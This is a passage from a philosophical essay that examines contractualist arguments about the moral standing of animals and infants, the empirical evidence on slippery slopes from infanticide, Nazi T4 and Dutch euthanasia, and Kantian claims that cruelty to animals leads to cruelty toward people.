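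The argument from stability is harder to confine to humans, because many people love their pets. In the essay, Carruthers replies that attachment to pets may come from local culture rather than human nature, in which case the contractors could arrange society so that this attachment does not interfere with moral decisions. He adds that it is rarely as deep as attachment to relatives. Most people think it would be wrong to keep a pet if a child's allergy to it were life-threatening, and hardly anyone would take up arms when the state puts down a dangerous dog. He also notes that the argument would protect only the kinds of animals that people often keep as pets.

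He also considers the Animal Liberation Front, whose members have used violence in defence of animals. He thinks the contractors should disregard this threat to stability because the activists act on moral beliefs, and contractors may not appeal to moral beliefs, their own or other people's.

An earlier objection by Boonin-Vail bears on whether Carruthers can say this. Boonin-Vail argued that if the contractors forbid public cruelty because it distresses animal lovers, they should also condemn factory farming, since many people are distressed to know what happens on factory farms and Carruthers himself was prepared to grant that cheaper meat is a trivial benefit. Carruthers advised such people not to think about it. But some do, and a contractor behind the veil has to allow that she may be one of them.

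Robinson (1994) replied in *Commentary* with a dilemma, which Boonin-Vail summarises in *Reply*. If the distress comes from a moral objection to factory farming, the contractors may not appeal to it. If it doesn't, it will usually be weaker than distress at cruelty that people see for themselves. Boonin-Vail agreed that the contractors have no moral objections while they bargain, but pointed out that they can predict that they may have some afterwards. Carruthers already asks the contractors to predict how people will distort moral principles.

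Boonin-Vail is right about this, and his point also applies to the violence of activists. The slippery slope argument is itself a prediction about people's moral mistakes. If contractors may plan for people who wrongly conclude that the unintelligent have no rights, they may also plan for people who wrongly conclude that animals do. Carruthers says that the activists are not entitled to their belief unless they can derive it from the contract, but this is unlikely to calm them if, as he also holds, most people are not very theoretical. A better reply is that the activists are few, whereas nearly everyone is attached to their family, though this would mean that animals lack standing partly because not enough people are willing to fight for them.

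### The parity objection

Boonin-Vail's most important objection concerns what the contractors want people to feel. Carruthers holds that cruelty to animals is wrong because it displays and encourages a trait that endangers people. The contractors therefore want everyone to have a sympathetic character. A sympathetic person helps an injured dog for the dog's sake, and will easily come to think that the dog's suffering matters in itself. In the book, Carruthers calls this thought an "illusion". In his view, it belongs to the level of settled attitudes, and at the level of theory we can see that these attitudes are justified only by their benefits to rational agents.

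But the theory justifies concern for infants in the same way. Boonin-Vail argues that if the dog's standing is an illusion because it rests on benefits to rational agents, so is the infant's. If the infant really has standing because the contractors have reason to want people to see her as having it, so does the dog. He insists only that the answer be the same for both.

Robinson tried to separate infants and senile people from animals by arguing that the contractors would accept more restrictions on how people treat infants than on how they treat animals. He also noted that Carruthers writes about these humans in terms of rights, but about animals mostly in terms of cruelty and sympathy. Boonin-Vail accepted that infants would get more protection, but replied that having fewer rights is not the same as having them less directly. Someone with three rights has them just as fully as someone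 with ten. A shorter list of duties toward animals therefore does not establish Carruthers's claim that they have no direct moral standing.

In his later essay, Carruthers returns to the distinction between levels. He says that kind people do act for the animal's sake, but that they must be kind because of wider effects on human beings. The same is true of infants on his account, so the distinction does not answer Boonin-Vail. He could better reply that the contractors agree to a rule giving infants rights, but for animals they agree only that people should develop a certain virtue. The contractors can foresee that kind people will come to believe that animals have moral standing, yet not make that belief one of the agreed principles. Carruthers also says in the essay that some contractors would veto a rule giving animals standing because of the costs and burdens it would impose.

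I think this reply would show that infants and animals can differ in standing, but for a different reason. Whether a being that is not a rational agent gets standing now depends on how much the rule would benefit the contractors and how much it would burden them. Infants get it because neglecting them is dangerous and protecting them is not too burdensome. If meat became easy to replace and cruelty to animals proved a serious danger to people, the same calculation might favour rights for animals.

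Wilson (2001), in *Carruthers and the Argument from Marginal Cases*, proposes a two-tiered theory that would make room for direct moral status within Carruthers's framework. Such a theory separates the principles people live by from the reasons for adopting them. An infant can then have direct status in the principles, even though the reasons for including her are about other people. Wilson acknowledges that this differs in important ways from the standard idea of direct moral status, but he thinks it vindicates Carruthers's claim about infants and senile people. He then argues that animals have direct status in the same sense. Carruthers had called the popular concern for animal rights a sign of moral decadence, and Wilson concludes that it is no more decadent than concern for the rights of infants and senile people.

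Carruthers could try to keep animals out of the first tier by appealing to culture. In the essay he suggests that kindness to animals is tied to kindness to people only in some societies, such as those where families keep pets and use them to teach children about cruelty. Elsewhere the two may be separate, and contractors would have no reason to require kindness to animals. Attachment to infants, by contrast, is universal. But when he discusses stable societies that practised infanticide in the 1992 book, he says his argument needs only the claim that denying infants standing would seriously harm a modern society. If a danger to modern societies is enough to give infants rights there, a danger to pet-keeping societies could be enough to give animals rights there. Carruthers would then have to rely on the size of the danger and the burden of avoiding it.

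### Green-skinned infants and the charge of begging the question

Norcross (2000), in *Three Approaches to the Ethical Status of Animals*, doubts that Carruthers's psychological claims are true. He observes that people with severe cognitive disabilities don't vote or go to college, and that this hasn't led to other people being excluded or to widespread unrest. This is weak evidence, because not being allowed to vote is very different from having no protection against being killed, and few parents would turn to violence because their child couldn't go to college. Norcross anticipates part of this reply, that such people have no interest in voting, but he doubts that most people distinguish between treating someone differently and caring less about her interests.

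Norcross's other argument accepts Carruthers's psychological claims. He imagines a new birth defect that causes a severe cognitive disability, turns the skin green and prevents any emotional bond between the child and her parents. Other children have the same disability without the green skin, and their parents love them. Denying moral standing only to the green children seems unlikely to start a slippery slope, because everyone can tell who they are, or to provoke resistance, because nobody loves them. Carruthers's arguments would then imply that only the other children have moral standing, although the two groups differ only in skin colour and in whether anyone loves them. Norcross says that no theory with this result deserves to be taken seriously.

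Norcross imagines Carruthers replying that the exclusion would be unstable because philosophers can show that skin colour is irrelevant. But philosophers also argue that the differences between animals and these humans are irrelevant. If such arguments can change a society in one case, he says, they should be able to in the other, and he doubts that they can in either.

Carruthers has a better reply, which is that skin colour is a bad basis for denying rights if the aim is to avoid abuse, because people have so often used it to deny rights to adults. He can also use the argument from sympathy, since the green children share human form and people who learned to ignore their cries might learn to ignore others'. Norcross could change the example so that only a blood test identified the children, who would live and die in institutions where few people saw them. The danger to others would then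 be much smaller, but it is hard to believe that the children's claim to protection would be weaker.

Norcross also charges contract theories with begging the question. He traces their reasoning: rationality matters because it makes reciprocity possible, reciprocity because it leads to cooperation, and cooperation because it benefits humans. Someone who then declares that benefiting humans is the ultimate goal of morality has assumed that animals' interests do not count equally. Against Carruthers, the charge would be that he has settled the result by letting only rational agents bargain and having them look after themselves. Swanson (2011), in *Contractualism and the Moral Status of Animals*, disputes this restriction to rational agents. Drawing on C. Tucker and C. MacDonald, she bases the criteria for a contracting agent on three characteristics that animals possess, and concludes that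 contractualism gives animals full moral standing.

Carruthers's 1992 answer to Regan also applies to Norcross. He thinks that humans have an innate desire to justify their actions in terms that others could freely accept, which evolved because it helped our species survive. He argues that if this is what morality is for us, there is no moral standpoint outside it from which anyone could require us to include animals. But the origin of a concept need not determine what it applies to. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, yet people who adopt children are not mistaken in loving them.

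The later essay avoids part of the problem by openly assuming that some version of contractualism is correct. Working out what follows from an assumption isn't circular, but an opponent who rejects the assumption has no reason to accept the conclusion, so Carruthers needs independent support for contractualism. He tests a moral theory partly by whether it agrees with our firmest moral convictions, and he says that contractualism looks doomed if it cannot protect senile people and those with severe cognitive disabilities. If it turned out that a society could safely leave them without rights, he would therefore have to give up contractualism before he gave up their rights. By his own method, then, we are more certain that these people have rights than of the psychological claims from which he derives them.

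## Have societies that left some humans unprotected become more dangerous for others?

Regan and Carruthers both predict that a society which leaves newborns unprotected will become more dangerous for everyone else, but neither gives evidence for this. There is some evidence from traditional societies that practised infanticide, Nazi Germany and the Netherlands. How much we can learn from it depends on how the danger would spread.

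### Four ways the danger could spread

Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* defines a slippery slope as any situation in which one decision makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a decision you oppose, even if the first doesn't logically require the second. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, by Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, similarly requires only that accepting one argument makes people more likely to accept a later one. To refute Carruthers on this definition, a critic has to show that enough people would keep treating the difference between newborns and adults as important, not just that the two are easy to tell apart.

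People who accept one distinction may go on to draw others, as Jonathan Glover described. If doctors may end the life of a newborn with a grave abnormality, what should they do about an equally grave abnormality that they can detect only at three months, or a slightly less serious one at birth?

Volokh shows that a policy can spread in this way even if nobody changes their mind. In his example, a state chooses between giving parents no vouchers for private schools, vouchers for secular private schools only, and vouchers for all private schools. The voters rank these options as follows:

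| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | Secular only | All |
| 20% | None | All | Secular only |
| 20% | Secular only | None | All |
| 10% | Secular only | All | None |
| 10% | All | None | Secular only |
| 30% | All | Secular only | None |

A direct vote between no vouchers and vouchers for all schools splits 50% to 50%. But vouchers for secular schools beat no vouchers by 60% to 40%, and once the state has them, extending vouchers to all schools also wins by 60% to 40%. The voters who decide the second vote would prefer no vouchers, but they dislike discrimination against religious schools even more than vouchers for all. As a result, those who wanted vouchers only for secular schools end up with the policy they like least.

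Something similar could happen if a law let researchers use newborns who have no relatives. Some voters who oppose all such research might still think that, if it happens anyway, sparing adults with the same mental capacities is unfair to the newborns. Their votes could extend the permission to adults with very severe cognitive disabilities. But hardly anyone would think it unfair to newborns that researchers may not kill schoolteachers, so this mechanism would probably stop well short of ordinary adults.

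Evidence that danger spreads by this route would include legislators who defended a second exclusion by citing the first, and similar societies that adopted neither. A society that kept its original line between protected and unprotected people for generations, even though some members argued for moving it, would be evidence against.

A court that allowed the vaccine trial would have to give a reason, which later courts could treat as precedent. If the reason were that the newborn has no awareness of herself as persisting through time, it would apply equally to some people with advanced dementia. The judges could limit their ruling to infants under a month old with no relatives, but Volokh argues that later judges may find this distinction unconvincing and feel obliged to treat like cases alike.

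In one of his examples, however, precedent expanded protection. American courts first gave strong protection to political advocacy, extended it to entertainment in 1948, and later extended it to most sexually explicit material, partly because they found it hard to draw a line between politics and entertainment. A judge who thought it arbitrary to protect people with dementia but not newborns could likewise restore the newborns' protection. Precedent is the easiest of the four routes to investigate, because judges publish their reasons. The prediction would be supported if judges relied on the newborn ruling when they withdrew protection from other people, and weakened if they kept refusing to extend the ruling.

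Leaving people with dementia unprotected might give other adults reason to fear for themselves, whereas killing newborns, as Bentham saw, does not. Older people might then hide their memory loss or avoid hospitals. Researchers could test this by comparing patients' trust in doctors, and how often they seek treatment, before and after a law removed the protection. If neither changed, that would suggest that fear is not an important way in which removing protection endangers others. Even a large change would support the argument only indirectly, because fear is bad for people but does not by itself violate their rights. Frightened people might also campaign to restore the protection, and so make their society safer.

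If the law leaves some humans unprotected, people might conclude that humans must earn protection through their abilities. As *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) explains, people who lack the time to study a question often treat the law as evidence about it. Someone who knows little about the drug peyote may infer from Congress's ban that it is dangerous. People can also infer a broader principle than legislators intended. Cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights might persuade some people only that the police may photograph offenders, and others that the state may record everything that happens in public.

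Volokh conjectures that the law influences attitudes most where people have no strong views and the subject seems to need expertise. If he is right, a law allowing research on newborns would have little effect on people's views about killing ordinary adults, which are already firm. It could have more effect on how they think about patients who are barely conscious. Researchers could test this by surveying attitudes to other groups before and after the law changed, both in that country and in one where it had not changed. If attitudes changed in the same way in both countries, the law probably didn't cause the change.

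Killing might also harden the people who do it, but the evidence about habits of cruelty comes mainly from psychology rather than from the history of whole societies.

### Infanticide in traditional societies

In *Contractualism and Animals*, Carruthers considers an objection from anthropology, citing Helga Kuhse and Peter Singer's *Should the Baby Live?* (1985). Very many societies have practised infanticide, often to limit their population. According to the objection, their members otherwise respected human life at least as much as we do and were loving towards the children they kept. In his later essay, Carruthers cites the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy on societies where a mother might abandon the smaller twin or a baby born deformed. He adds that some Inuit groups reportedly left old people to die in the snow once they could no longer travel.

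If this description is accurate, people can withdraw protection from some newborns while still protecting everyone else. But it is a strong claim that these societies respected other lives as much as we do. Establishing it would require comparing how often adults killed one another there and in otherwise similar societies without infanticide. Carruthers does not dispute the description, but offers three replies.

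Carruthers argues that long-standing custom, and often religion, kept these practices stable. In a modern society, people have to be able to defend moral rules in open discussion, so we could not rely on tradition to keep a line in place. This is reasonable, but it weakens his argument. He derived the danger from very general facts that were equally true of traditional societies, such as that babies gradually become adults and that most people are not theorists. If custom was enough to prevent the slide there, he needs evidence that nothing in a modern society could do the same, but he says only that a rule denying infants standing "would be disastrous for us".

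A modern statute could also draw a line as clear as the one custom drew in ancient Athens, where a family formally accepted a newborn at a ceremony some days after the birth. Kuhse and Singer once suggested 28 days after birth. People disagree about whether 18 is the right voting age, but they don't take the vote away from 30-year-olds as a result.

Carruthers also says that almost all of these societies were close to starvation, and that parents killed babies to save their older children. He compares their situation to that of two divers, Doris and Diana, who are trapped on the sea bed with six hours of oxygen and at least twelve hours to wait for rescue. Diana cannot survive without Doris's help anyway. Carruthers thinks that Doris may kill her, and that doing so would not deny Diana's moral standing.

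The comparison suits a mother who has enough milk for only one of her twins, but not the Roman families who abandoned infants in a wealthy empire, or families that killed healthy daughters and kept their sons. Rome does not help Carruthers's critics much either. Romans kept slaves and watched people being killed for entertainment, so they hardly respected other lives as much as we do. But there is no good reason to think that abandoning infants made them cruel to slaves.

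Finally, Carruthers argues that keeping a helpless infant alive is a matter of beneficence rather than justice. A man who ignores a drowning child because he is rushing his own child to an emergency operation violates nobody's rights. In the later essay, Carruthers adds that infants and old people in these societies died because others stopped supporting them, not because anyone killed them. This is not true of all infanticide, since parents have also smothered and drowned babies. Parents normally owe more to their own child than a passer-by owes to a stranger's.

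The arguments from scarcity and from beneficence both imply that these societies may never have denied infants moral standing. If so, these societies don't show that denying it is safe. But Carruthers's prediction is then also about a kind of society for which we have almost no evidence. Unlike parents who abandoned a baby during a famine, a society that allowed the vaccine trial would be letting researchers kill a child because of what she lacks, even though it could easily afford to raise her.

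### The Nazi killing of disabled people

Doctors and officials in Nazi Germany began killing disabled children in 1939, at first those under three and later older ones. From January 1940 to August 1941 they also gassed about 70,000 adult patients in a programme that historians call T4. They continued killing patients afterwards by starvation and drug overdoses. Some of the T4 staff went on to run the death camps at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, where the Nazis murdered well over a million Jews.

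In 1949, Leo Alexander, a psychiatrist who had advised the prosecution at the Nuremberg trial of Nazi doctors, published an influential explanation of their crimes in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He argued that the crimes grew from "small beginnings", when doctors accepted that some lives were not worth living. In his account, doctors first thought this of severely and chronically ill people, but gradually extended it to people they considered socially unproductive or politically or racially unwanted. His account closely fits the argument from societal risk.

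The order of events does not fit Alexander's account well. The Nazis opened concentration camps for their political opponents in 1933, deprived Jews of citizenship in 1935 and organised nationwide violence against them in 1938. The regime was therefore already violating the rights of ordinary adults before the first killings of disabled children in 1939. The idea of lives not worth living was older than the regime, though, since the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche had defended killing some incurable patients in 1920. But eugenicists were also influential in the United States and Sweden, which sterilised many disabled people and did not go on to murder them. The idea may have made mass killing more likely in Germany, but other conditions were clearly needed too.

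Other critics point out that the killing did not start with an acceptance of mercy killing. Euthanasia remained a crime under German law, and there is no known record of a Nazi doctor killing a patient because the patient was suffering intolerably from a fatal illness. The regime wanted to remove people whom it considered hereditarily inferior and expensive to look after. The historian Henry Friedlander argued that the same belief in human inequality led the regime to murder disabled people, Jews and Roma. If so, the murder of Jews and Roma might have happened even without the earlier murder of disabled people.

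Yet Friedlander also regarded the murder of disabled people as the first chapter of the genocide, and there is strong evidence of a causal connection between the two. T4 gave officials a method of killing large numbers of people and a staff experienced in using it. This is closer to what Volokh calls a cost-lowering slippery slope, where the first step makes the second easier to carry out, than to any of the four routes. His example is gun registration, which could make confiscation easier because the government would know who owns guns. A society that stopped protecting newborns would not automatically build an organisation for killing people, but one that regularly killed newborns for research might.

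T4 is poor evidence for the public message route because the regime kept the programme secret. Fear did, however, contribute to opposition to the killing. In a sermon in August 1941, Bishop Clemens von Galen warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, badly wounded soldiers and everyone who grew old would be in danger. Hitler stopped the gassing of patients that month, though historians disagree about how much the protests influenced him.

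Many of the victims were adults with schizophrenia or epilepsy who could reason, make plans and understand what was happening to them. Such people have full moral status on almost any theory, so murdering them already violated undisputed rights. This is a further difficulty for the argument, which needs evidence of what happens after a society fails to protect beings who may lack moral status.

### Dutch euthanasia and its spread

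In the Netherlands, "euthanasia" normally means that a doctor ends a patient's life at the patient's explicit request. Volokh describes how Dutch courts declined to punish doctors for helping patients die, first when the patients were terminally ill and later when they were suffering unbearably but not dying. In 1992 a court accepted mental suffering as a reason. A 1994 case concerned a 50-year-old woman whose distress came partly from the deaths of her two sons. The judges found the doctor guilty because he had not followed the required procedures, but they imposed no punishment. They reasoned that it mattered whether the suffering was irreversible, not where it came from.

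This is good evidence that judges extend a permission for the sake of consistency. But everyone concerned had asked to die, so people who believe that competent adults may make this choice would say the courts corrected an unfair restriction. A more relevant question for the argument from societal risk is whether doctors became more willing to end the lives of people who had not asked.

Since 1990, national surveys in the Netherlands have measured how often doctors end a patient's life without an explicit request. According to Statistics Netherlands' *Deaths by medical end-of-life decision; age, cause of death* (2023), each survey uses a random sample of death certificates from August to November of the survey year. Doctors then complete a questionnaire about the deaths. Cases without an explicit request made up 0.8% of all deaths in 1990, about 0.7% in 1995 and 2001, 0.4% in 2005, 0.2% in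 2010 and 0.3% in 2015. The 1990 figure is based on 45 cases among 5,197 deaths, and the 2010 figure on 13 among 6,861. The fall between those years is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the small rise in 2015 easily could be.

The decline in these figures is the opposite of what one would expect if allowing euthanasia had weakened doctors' respect for patients who do not ask for it. But the surveys began 17 years after a Dutch court first treated a doctor who had performed euthanasia leniently, so they cannot show what doctors did before then. The decline also depends on how doctors classify what they do. *End-of-Life Decisions in the Netherlands over 25 Years* (2017), a letter by van der Heide and van Delden, reports that doctors kept patients continuously and deeply sedated until death in 18.3% of all deaths in 2015, up from 8.2% in 2005.

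The bioethics news site BioEdge (2025) accepts that sedation is sometimes appropriate for otherwise untreatable pain, but warns that it can also be "slow euthanasia" that escapes scrutiny. The recorded rate of killing without a request fell by only half a percentage point between 1990 and 2015. If even a small proportion of the sedated patients were killed without a request, the true rate did not fall. The surveys do not establish that this happened, and sedation often does not hasten death.

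Euthanasia on request has become much more common. Dutch doctors reported 1,933 cases in 2005 and 6,361 in 2019 (*Incidence and Prevalence of Reported Euthanasia Cases in Belgium, 2002 to 2023*). In a motion in the Dutch parliament, *Motie van het lid Bikker c.s*, Bikker (2024) put the share at 5.1% of all deaths in 2022 and complained that the fourth official evaluation of the euthanasia law had not explained the rise. Critics see a change in what society regards as a normal death. Supporters can reply that more people now want this option and have access to it. Very few reported cases involve children. *The legal relevance of a minor patient's wish to die* reports 17 cases among patients aged 12 to 18 between 2002 and November 2022.

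Cases involving dementia bear more directly on the argument. In 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court decided that doctors could act on an earlier written request for euthanasia from a patient with advanced dementia, without checking whether the patient still wanted to die. Reported euthanasia of people with dementia rose from 170 cases in 2020 to 282 in 2022. Most of these patients may still have been able to speak for themselves, so the rise may not be due to the ruling. But people who doubt that a written request can bind one's later self will think the ruling removed some protection.

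### The Groningen Protocol

Dutch doctors have also ended the lives of severely ill newborns, who cannot ask to die. Verhagen (2013), in *The Groningen Protocol for newborn euthanasia*, describes how he and other doctors came to write rules for such cases. They had treated a baby with a lethal skin disease that caused extreme pain. Her parents asked them to end her life, and the doctors thought the request understandable but refused because they feared prosecution. Their protocol, published in 2005, requires a confirmed diagnosis and prognosis, unbearable suffering that nobody can relieve, a second opinion from an independent doctor, both parents' consent, and a careful procedure.

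The protocol did not change the statute. *Attitudes among the general Austrian population towards neonatal euthanasia* describes the practice as still illegal and notes that the 2002 euthanasia law does not mention newborns. Verhagen calls it a legal option because court rulings give doctors who follow the rules reasonable confidence that they will not be punished. Since 2007, doctors have reported cases to a committee of doctors, lawyers and ethicists before prosecutors consider them.

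Verhagen found that reported cases fell from 15 to 2 over five years, although opponents had predicted that the protocol would lead to many more deaths. All 15 earlier cases involved spina bifida, a malformation of the spine, and both later ones involved the lethal skin disease. He attributes the fall to a change in prenatal care. From 2007 all pregnant women could have a free scan at 20 weeks. Previously, only older women and those with a medical reason could get one. Abortions of fetuses with spina bifida then increased considerably.

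Verhagen concludes that both sides were wrong, because the protocol neither started a slide nor brought complete openness. Before 2005, surveys had suggested that doctors ended the lives of 15 to 20 newborns a year and reported only about 15% to 20% of these cases. Even after 2005, researchers found a case in which a doctor had deliberately increased a baby's morphine until the baby died, recorded the death as natural and never reported it. Some doctors also gave dying babies muscle-paralysing drugs to stop them gasping, and regarded this as palliative care. Doctors may therefore have killed more newborns than the two reported cases.

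Welie (2020), in *Euthanasia and Slippery Slopes*, sees the protocol itself as a clear example of a slippery slope. Dutch society first allowed euthanasia for adults who asked for it, and later for patients who could not ask. A later fall in the number of cases does not answer Welie's objection, which is about what became acceptable. *The "gray zone" in pediatric end-of-life care* raises a related worry that doctors may misjudge an infant's future quality of life and that poverty or social pressure may influence parents.

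If Welie is right, the slide started with competent adults and ended with newborns. The argument from societal risk predicts a slide in the other direction, in which people who stop protecting newborns become more dangerous to adults. Unrequested killing among all patients kept declining after the protocol appeared, until 2010, and this gives no sign of such a slide.

A more recent change fits the prediction better. In 2024 the Netherlands introduced rules for ending the lives of incurably ill children aged one to twelve who are suffering unbearably. The permission first covered newborns and now also covers children who can talk and make friends, and whose right to life hardly anyone disputes. Critics can reasonably say that the first step led to the second. Defenders can reply that both sets of rules rest on the principle that doctors may end suffering they cannot relieve in any other way.

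That defence also shows that the Dutch rules have little in common with the vaccine trial. They contain no claim that newborns lack rights, and they require the doctor to act for the child's own sake. A doctor could follow them while believing that a baby has the same moral status as an adult. If the Dutch remain just as considerate towards everyone else, it may be because they never stopped thinking of newborns as people who matter.

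### What such evidence can show

In the earlier invented example, permission to kill unwanted newborns raised violent deaths from about 100 a year to about 110. If we compared the ten years before the change with the ten years after it, chance alone would typically make the yearly averages differ by about four or five deaths. A difference of ten would therefore stand out, but only if nothing else had changed. Over twenty years, changes in policing, drug use, emergency medicine and the number of young men can easily alter the death rate by more than that.

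Researchers usually deal with this problem by comparing the country that changed its law with others that kept the old one. With only one or two countries on each side, a single unusual event could decide the result. Countries also do not adopt such laws at random. A country whose people trust their doctors is probably more willing to allow euthanasia for newborns, and may also be less likely to abuse the permission. Its good record would then be a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere.

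The choice of cases also creates a bias. People discuss Nazi Germany as a slippery slope because it ended in genocide. Societies that excluded some group and then did nothing worse attract much less attention. Volokh recommends studying cases in which a slide seemed plausible but didn't happen. To find them, researchers would have to list the exclusions before looking at what followed.

Even a good comparison would need an agreed measure of harm. *Value-impregnated factual claims and slippery-slope arguments* describes the feared process as a slow change in a society's moral standards, in which each step influences the next. People who have lived through such a change may not regard the result as harmful. Records of homicide or unrequested killing partly avoid this problem, but someone still has to decide which deaths count.

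Leaving some humans unprotected seems unlikely to quickly make a society dangerous for everyone else, because many traditional societies seem to have abandoned some newborns without becoming so. The evidence cannot rule out a small increase in danger, especially in a modern society that openly denied newborns' rights. But this uncertainty does not support the argument, because a small risk that hasn't been ruled out would not outweigh the deaths that an earlier vaccine could prevent.

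## Does the treatment of animals and machines change how people treat one another?

Hardly anyone has studied whether people who kill newborns become harsher towards adults. But philosophers have argued for centuries about a similar question concerning animals, and social scientists have collected evidence on it. The debate now extends to robots and chatbots, which most people think cannot suffer.

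### Kant on cruelty and habit

Immanuel Kant held that only beings who can govern themselves by reason have dignity, the kind of value that requires others to act for their sake. He thought animals lacked this ability and concluded that we have no direct duties to them, but he still wanted people to be kind to them. In his lectures on ethics, he described a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. According to Kant, the man fails in no duty to the dog, but he damages the humane feelings he ought to show towards people, since "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Kant also told his students that the English kept butchers, surgeons and doctors off juries because their work had hardened them to death.

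Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. If we regularly treat animals badly, we become more likely to treat humans badly.
2. It is wrong to make ourselves more likely to mistreat people.
3. So it is wrong to mistreat animals.

The word "regularly" matters, because a habit takes more than one act to form, and the man in Kant's example shoots only one dog. Step 2 is too strong as it stands. Working night shifts may make a nurse more likely to snap at her children, but it doesn't follow that she ought to give up nursing. As in the argument from societal risk, we have to compare the danger with what we would lose by avoiding it.

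In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argued that people have a duty to themselves to be kind to animals, because cruelty weakens a sympathy that helps them treat other people well. The argument for protecting newborns for the sake of everyone's rights needs only the causal claim in step 1, with newborns in place of animals, and not the duty to oneself.

### Carruthers on cruel characters

Suppose you turn a corner and find some teenagers about to set fire to a cat. Carruthers agrees that they are doing something very wrong, although he thinks the cat has no moral standing. In his view, the act is wrong because it shows cruelty, which is a bad trait because cruel people are likely to violate other people's rights.

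To show that we judge acts in this way, he describes Lazy Jane, a doctor drinking in a hotel bar during a medical conference when a man collapses with a heart attack. She feels no impulse to help and keeps sipping her martini. Dozens of other doctors can see the man and quickly reach him, so her inaction harms nobody, and the man had no claim on her help in particular. We still think badly of what she did because it shows how little other people's suffering matters to her.

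Carruthers explains such judgements by returning to his imagined contract between rational agents. The contractors know that people often have to act too quickly to work out what the rules require. They should therefore agree to develop feelings that make right action more likely, and to praise or blame people for the traits their acts display.

The argument from societal risk requires cruelty to animals to be a cause of cruel character, and not only a sign of it. If the teenagers were already cruel, Carruthers can condemn what they do to the cat for revealing it, but stopping them would make other people safer only by deterring them or by alerting the police to them. Carruthers says that cruel acts both display and encourage the trait. As evidence, he reports that an officer of Britain's Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals told him the society had amassed "voluminous evidence"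 that people who are cruel to animals are also likely to be cruel to humans. Even if the officer was right, that would show only that the two kinds of cruelty tend to occur in the same people.

Carruthers concedes that the link between how people treat animals and how they treat one another may exist only where children learn kindness through pets. He says someone in another culture who slowly strangles a dog because this is supposed to improve the meat would not be displaying cruelty, although someone who did the same in the West would be.

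This concession weakens the habit argument in a way that Carruthers does not discuss. If the danger comes from how a society brings up its children, the society could reduce it by teaching kindness without using animals as examples, instead of protecting animals. Leaving newborns out of that teaching would be harder, because they look and sound like the people whom children must learn not to hurt, and nearly every family has had one.

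### Sebo's objection

Sebo (2005), in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, argues that Kant's own principles should have led him to direct duties to animals. Kant tells us to treat humanity, by which he means rational nature, always as an end and never merely as a means. Sebo reasons that if only rational nature matters for its own sake, we owe one another directly only what respects or preserves the capacity to reason. Cutting off a woman's arm leaves her reason intact, so the duty not to do it would be indirect, like the duty not to damage her car. Surgeons would also have a direct duty to operate without an anaesthetic, because it suspends the patient's reason.

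Sebo thinks we can avoid these absurd results only by accepting that assault is wrong because the victim wants not to be hurt. We use reason to work out which desires deserve respect, but a being can have such a desire without being able to reason. Animals also want not to be hurt, so on this view we have a direct duty to them not to hurt them.

Kantians have a good reply about adults, but it does not extend to newborns. Cutting off a woman's arm against her will overrules her decision about her own body, and so uses her merely as a means, no matter how well she can reason afterwards. Giving an anaesthetic to a patient who has agreed to it respects her decision. A newborn has made no decision that anyone could overrule, but it would still be terrible to cut off her arm.

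Sebo considers other ways Kantians have tried to include humans who cannot reason. Laurence Thomas suggested that animals and people with severe cognitive disabilities both lack the ability to reason, but that only the people ought to have had it. Sebo answers that a rock injected with a "rationality serum" that failed to work would not gain moral status because it was meant to be rational. Thomas could reply that a disabled child, unlike a rock, belongs to a kind of being that normally reasons, but he would then have to explain why her treatment should depend on what is normal for her kind. Sebo thinks such humans matter because they can feel pain, pleasure and happiness, as many animals can.

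None of this refutes Kant's claim that cruelty to animals hardens people, since cruelty might both wrong the animal and harden the person who commits it. Sebo objects to the appeal to habit because it implies that our duties regarding animals would vanish if hurting animals turned out to have no effect on people.

### Animal abuse and violence

Many American states have laws that recognise a link between animal abuse and child abuse. Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, accepts that the two often occur together but warns against concluding that one leads to the other. If a man beats his dog and his son, hurting the dog may have led him to hurt the boy, or the other way round. A bad temper, a drinking problem or his own violent childhood may also have caused both. Protecting the dog would have kept him from becoming violent to his son only in the first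 case.

Arnold Arluke and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *The Relationship of Animal Abuse to Violence and Other Forms of Antisocial Behavior* (1999). They used the files of a Massachusetts animal protection society to identify 153 people who had abused animals, then compared the abusers' criminal records with those of 153 neighbours of the same sex and similar age.

| Type of offence on record | Animal abusers | Neighbours |
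|---|---|---|
| Violence | 37% | 7% |
| Property | 44% | 11% |
| Drugs | 37% | 11% |
| Public disorder | 37% | 12% |

The abusers were about five times as likely as their neighbours to have a record of violence, but they were also three to four times as likely to have committed each of the other kinds of offence. If hurting animals led to violence mainly by dulling sympathy, one would not expect it to be linked to drug offences almost as strongly as to assault. The order of events did not fit Kant's claim either, since the animal abuse was no more likely to come before the violent offences than after them. These findings suggest that many of the abusers broke rules of all kinds. But the police seldom record what children do to animals, so some of these people may have begun abusing animals long before their first recorded offence.

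In a 2013 meta-analysis of earlier studies, Glenn Walters found that animal cruelty correlated about as strongly with non-violent crime as with violent crime. In 2014 he used a better design for studying childhood cruelty, examining data on 1,336 young American offenders whom researchers had interviewed repeatedly over several years. Those who had been cruel to animals as children went on to commit more offences than the others, even after he allowed for age, race, sex and early behaviour problems. This was as true of crimes committed for money as of aggressive ones. Hostility and callousness accounted for part of the connection, and Walters thought cruelty might be one cause of later offending in general.

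The lack of any special connection between animal cruelty and violence counts against Kant's explanation, but it matters less to the argument from societal risk, because theft violates people's rights too. A more serious problem is that Walters could not account for everything that might make a child both cruel and dishonest. His subjects were also already serious offenders, so they may tell us little about people who would hurt an animal only if the law and their neighbours approved.

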